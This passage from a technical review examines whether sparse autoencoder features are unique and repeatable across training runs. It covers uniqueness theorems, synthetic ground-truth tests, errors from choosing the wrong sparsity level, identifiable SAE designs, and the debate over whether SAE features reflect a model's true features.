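The theorem covers only dictionaries that reconstruct activations perfectly, which real SAEs don't do. Gerasimov and colleagues' main TopK SAEs, for example, explained about 89% of the variance on GPT-2.

The amount of data the theorem requires is another problem. One version of Hillar and Sommer's theorem requires k + 1 random examples of every possible combination of k directions. The TopK SAE for which Song and colleagues report the highest agreement on Pythia-160M has 16,384 latents, 20 of them active at a time. That allows about 8 × 10⁶⁵ combinations, so the theorem would require more than 10⁶⁷ examples, but the SAE was trained on 500 million tokens. Fewer examples may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Many combinations may also never occur in text, for example if one feature appears only when another is present.

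The theorem also assumes that activations are sparse sums. A model may instead represent some concepts along curves, as Llama seems to do for days of the week. Song and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can verify this assumption from a finite sample, so they treat high agreement on real activations as evidence of approximate consistency, not proof that the dictionary is unique.

The encoder in Song and colleagues' proof can return negative activations. Most SAEs can't, so their dictionaries often contain pairs of nearly opposite directions. An exactly opposite pair breaks the spark condition even for k = 1, because a positive amount of one direction equals a negative amount of the other.

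Finally, the theorem applies to dictionaries that already fit the data. It doesn't guarantee that training will find one.

### Tests with known features

Researchers can check how well agreement reflects the truth by generating data from directions they have chosen. Song and colleagues did this with 16 true directions in an eight-dimensional space, combining 3 of them in each vector, and TopK SAEs with 16 latents scored 0.97 for recovery. There are 560 ways to choose 3 directions from 16, so the 50,000 vectors included about 89 examples of each combination, far more than the four the theorem requires.

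Agreement between seeds, measured by PW-MCC, rose with recovery during training and ended at a similar value. In this test, a researcher without the ground truth could therefore have used agreement as a good substitute for recovery.

The substitute worked less well when the dictionary was the wrong size:

| Dictionary | True directions | Latents | Recovery of the truth | Agreement between seeds |
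|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too large | 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Too small | 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

For the large dictionary, recovery covers only the best one-to-one partners for the 80 true directions, while agreement covers all 160 latents. If those 80 partners had an average agreement of 0.95, an average of 0.59 among the other 80 latents would bring the overall agreement down to 0.77.

Song and colleagues found that the spare latents tend to be near-duplicates of true directions. One run might have three latents for a direction and another run only one, which leaves two latents to pair with something else. Agreement can therefore be low even when both runs have found every true direction.

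The scores for the small dictionary are less impressive than they look. In a nearly identical test, the SAEs scored 0.74 for recovery and 0.62 for agreement, but the vectors had only 20 dimensions. By a rough calculation, random directions in that space would score about 0.65 and 0.5, so the SAEs beat chance only modestly.

In more realistic data, good reconstruction can hide poor recovery. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, generate large artificial datasets whose features overlap, correlate and form hierarchies. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports how four types of SAE did on this benchmark, including these results:

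| SAE type | Active latents | Explained variance | Similarity to true features |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 20 | 89.7% | 0.644 |
| TopK | 100 | 94.7% | 0.825 |
| BatchTopK | 100 | 89.1% | 0.489 |
| JumpReLU | 100 | 88.9% | 0.499 |
| Matryoshka | 100 | 84.0% | 0.375 |

The TopK SAE with 20 active latents and the BatchTopK SAE with 100 explain almost the same share of the variance, but the TopK SAE's directions are much closer to the true ones. These scores don't compare seeds, so the SAEs that recovered the features poorly may or may not have agreed with one another.

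### Mistakes that every run can make

A wrong sparsity setting can move the learned features away from the true ones in every run. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied SAEs with too few active latents. They generated vectors from five perpendicular features, with two active on average, and made one feature correlate with the other four. An SAE that also averaged two active latents learned all five features exactly.

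They then started another SAE at the correct answer but allowed it an average of only 1.8 active latents. Training moved it away, and the latents for the four other features each absorbed part of the feature that correlated with them. This part was positive if the two features tended to occur together and negative if they tended to occur apart.

The SAE makes this mistake because doing so reduces the reconstruction error. Suppose two perpendicular features each have a strength of 1, and only one latent can fire at a time. Feature 1 occurs alone in 40% of cases, both features occur in another 40%, and neither occurs in the remaining 20%. With the correct directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), the SAE misses one feature whenever both occur, so its average squared error is 0.4. Tilting the first direction to about (0.83, 0.55) lowers the error to about 0.15. The tilted direction still has a similarity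 of 0.83 to feature 1, so it would count as a successful recovery at the usual threshold of 0.7.

The same thing happened in a larger test with 50 features, 11 of them active on average. With only 5 active latents, a trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true features had an error of 4.88. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that, for a simplified SAE, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error when too few latents can fire, so training will not settle there whatever the starting weights.

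This doesn't prove that every run learns the same wrong dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained with several seeds but compared summary statistics and did not match individual latents between runs. The mixtures depend on correlations in the data, which are the same for every seed, so the errors probably recur to some extent.

*Feature Hedging* (2025) describes a simpler case in which the error must recur. An SAE has one latent for two features, and feature 2 occurs only when feature 1 is present. The loss has a single minimum, where the latent's direction lies between the direction of feature 1 and the sum of the two features' directions. Every run that reaches this minimum learns the same wrong direction, with perfect repeatability.

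The problem may affect SAEs for language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the right number of active latents for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B is about 200 to 250, based on how similar the decoder directions are to one another and how well the latents identify known concepts. On the same layer, Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs agreed most with one another when 80 latents were active. If the estimate is right, a researcher who chose the setting with the best agreement would get latents that mix features.

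The comparison isn't exact, because the estimate is indirect and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs. But Gerasimov and colleagues also found more stable features when fewer latents were active, and most of the public SAEs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso surveyed have fewer than 100 active latents. Song and colleagues warn that high agreement and poor reconstruction together may mean that k is too low and every run has found the same incomplete dictionary.

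### Identifiable SAEs

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) ask when SAEs must agree, leaving aside whether their features are true. They call an SAE identifiable if independent runs, given unlimited data, learn nearly the same dictionary and activations, apart from the latents' order and signs.

The activations need a separate check because even a perfectly repeatable dictionary can represent the same input in several ways. Two SAEs could both learn the four directions in the spark example, but represent (0.6, 0.8, 0) differently, one with a single latent and the other with two. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries there is always a second encoder that reconstructs the data equally well but uses different latents on some inputs.

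They also prove that dictionaries and activations must nearly agree if the reconstruction error is low, the latents occur in sufficiently varied combinations, and the dictionary roughly preserves lengths:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

Here z is a list of activations, D is the dictionary and δ is a small number. Earlier versions of this condition had to hold for every possible combination of latents, which is impractical to check. Nelson and colleagues require it only for the latents active on any two inputs that occur, so it can be estimated from a trained SAE. When they later formalised the proof in Lean, a proof checker, they found that one of their assumptions about varied activations was too weak and replaced it.

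To make SAEs more identifiable, they changed the TopK design in three steps. They allowed negative activations, added a penalty that encourages the dictionary to preserve lengths, and replaced the single-step encoder with one that refines its answer over five steps. They tested each version on Pythia-160M and on artificial data made from 4,096 random directions. The overlap in the table is the number of latents active in both runs, divided by the number active in at least one, after matching:

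| SAE | Artificial data: similarity of directions | Artificial data: overlap | Pythia: similarity of directions | Pythia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| With negative activations | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| With the length penalty as well | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| With the five-step encoder as well | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

The full version is almost perfectly repeatable on the artificial data. On Pythia, it reconstructs activations best of the four but is slightly less repeatable than an ordinary TopK SAE. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the best solution is hard to find when training on real activations. The artificial data also disadvantages ordinary TopK SAEs because its true activations can be negative.

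Greater repeatability did not make the SAEs more useful either. The version whose only change is to allow negative activations was the most repeatable on Pythia, but it did slightly worse than TopK on all four tests of usefulness, which included identifying known concepts and removing unwanted correlations. The test of removing unwanted correlations may favour TopK, because the test sets latents to zero, and zero has a clearer meaning when activations can't be negative.

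Nelson and colleagues do not claim that their SAEs recover a model's true features. They consider repeatability a minimum requirement, since two different dictionaries can't both be the correct one.

### "It does not recur, so it is an artefact"

That minimum applies to whole dictionaries. Calling a single latent an artefact because it has no match also requires assuming that every good training run would find the feature if the model had it, and that the matching rule would then recognise it.

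A good run can miss a feature because the dictionary is too small. Suppose a model has 800 features and each SAE has room for 80. If two SAEs each learned a random 80, they would share only about 8. About 90 per cent of the latents in each would have no match, even though all of them represented true features. A larger dictionary could include more of the features, but it can also contain spare latents with no match in another run. Training runs can also get stuck in different local optima, so a run may miss a feature it had room for.

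The matching rule can also fail if another run splits the feature or covers the same subspace with different directions. Paulo and Belrose found unmatched latents with clear, accurate explanations, as we would expect if some runs miss real features.

A missing match is better evidence that a latent is an artefact when these explanations are unlikely. The evidence is stronger if the latent stays unmatched in larger dictionaries and after longer training, if no group of latents in the other runs does the same job, and if removing the latent hardly changes the model's output on the inputs where it fires.

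### Two views of SAE features

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space rather than a complete list of the features a model really uses. In their view, the search for features is a search for useful ways to divide the space into categories, which can be divided further. Two SAEs could then divide the space differently without either being wrong.

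Song and colleagues respond that much of the inconsistency is avoidable, citing the PW-MCC of about 0.80 that their TopK SAEs reached. They accept that features from a single run are useful for exploration, but they want claims about causes or safety to be backed by measured agreement between runs. They also argue that if features change from run to run, any larger mechanism that researchers describe in terms of those features is doubtful too. They call mainly on researchers who design new SAEs or release SAEs for reuse to report this agreement, and they find that two or three runs are usually enough to estimate it.

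Song and colleagues show that a training recipe can produce similar dictionaries each time. Paulo and Belrose could accept this and still doubt that the features in those dictionaries are the model's own, since PCA would pass the same test perfectly. Song and colleagues also say that consistent features can give plausible but false explanations, and that consistency can't replace tests of whether an explanation reflects what the model does.

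But unstable SAEs don't show that a model lacks a single correct set of features. Nelson and colleagues generated artificial data from one true dictionary, yet ordinary TopK SAEs trained on it had an average similarity of only 0.606 between seeds. A different SAE design raised that similarity to 0.999.
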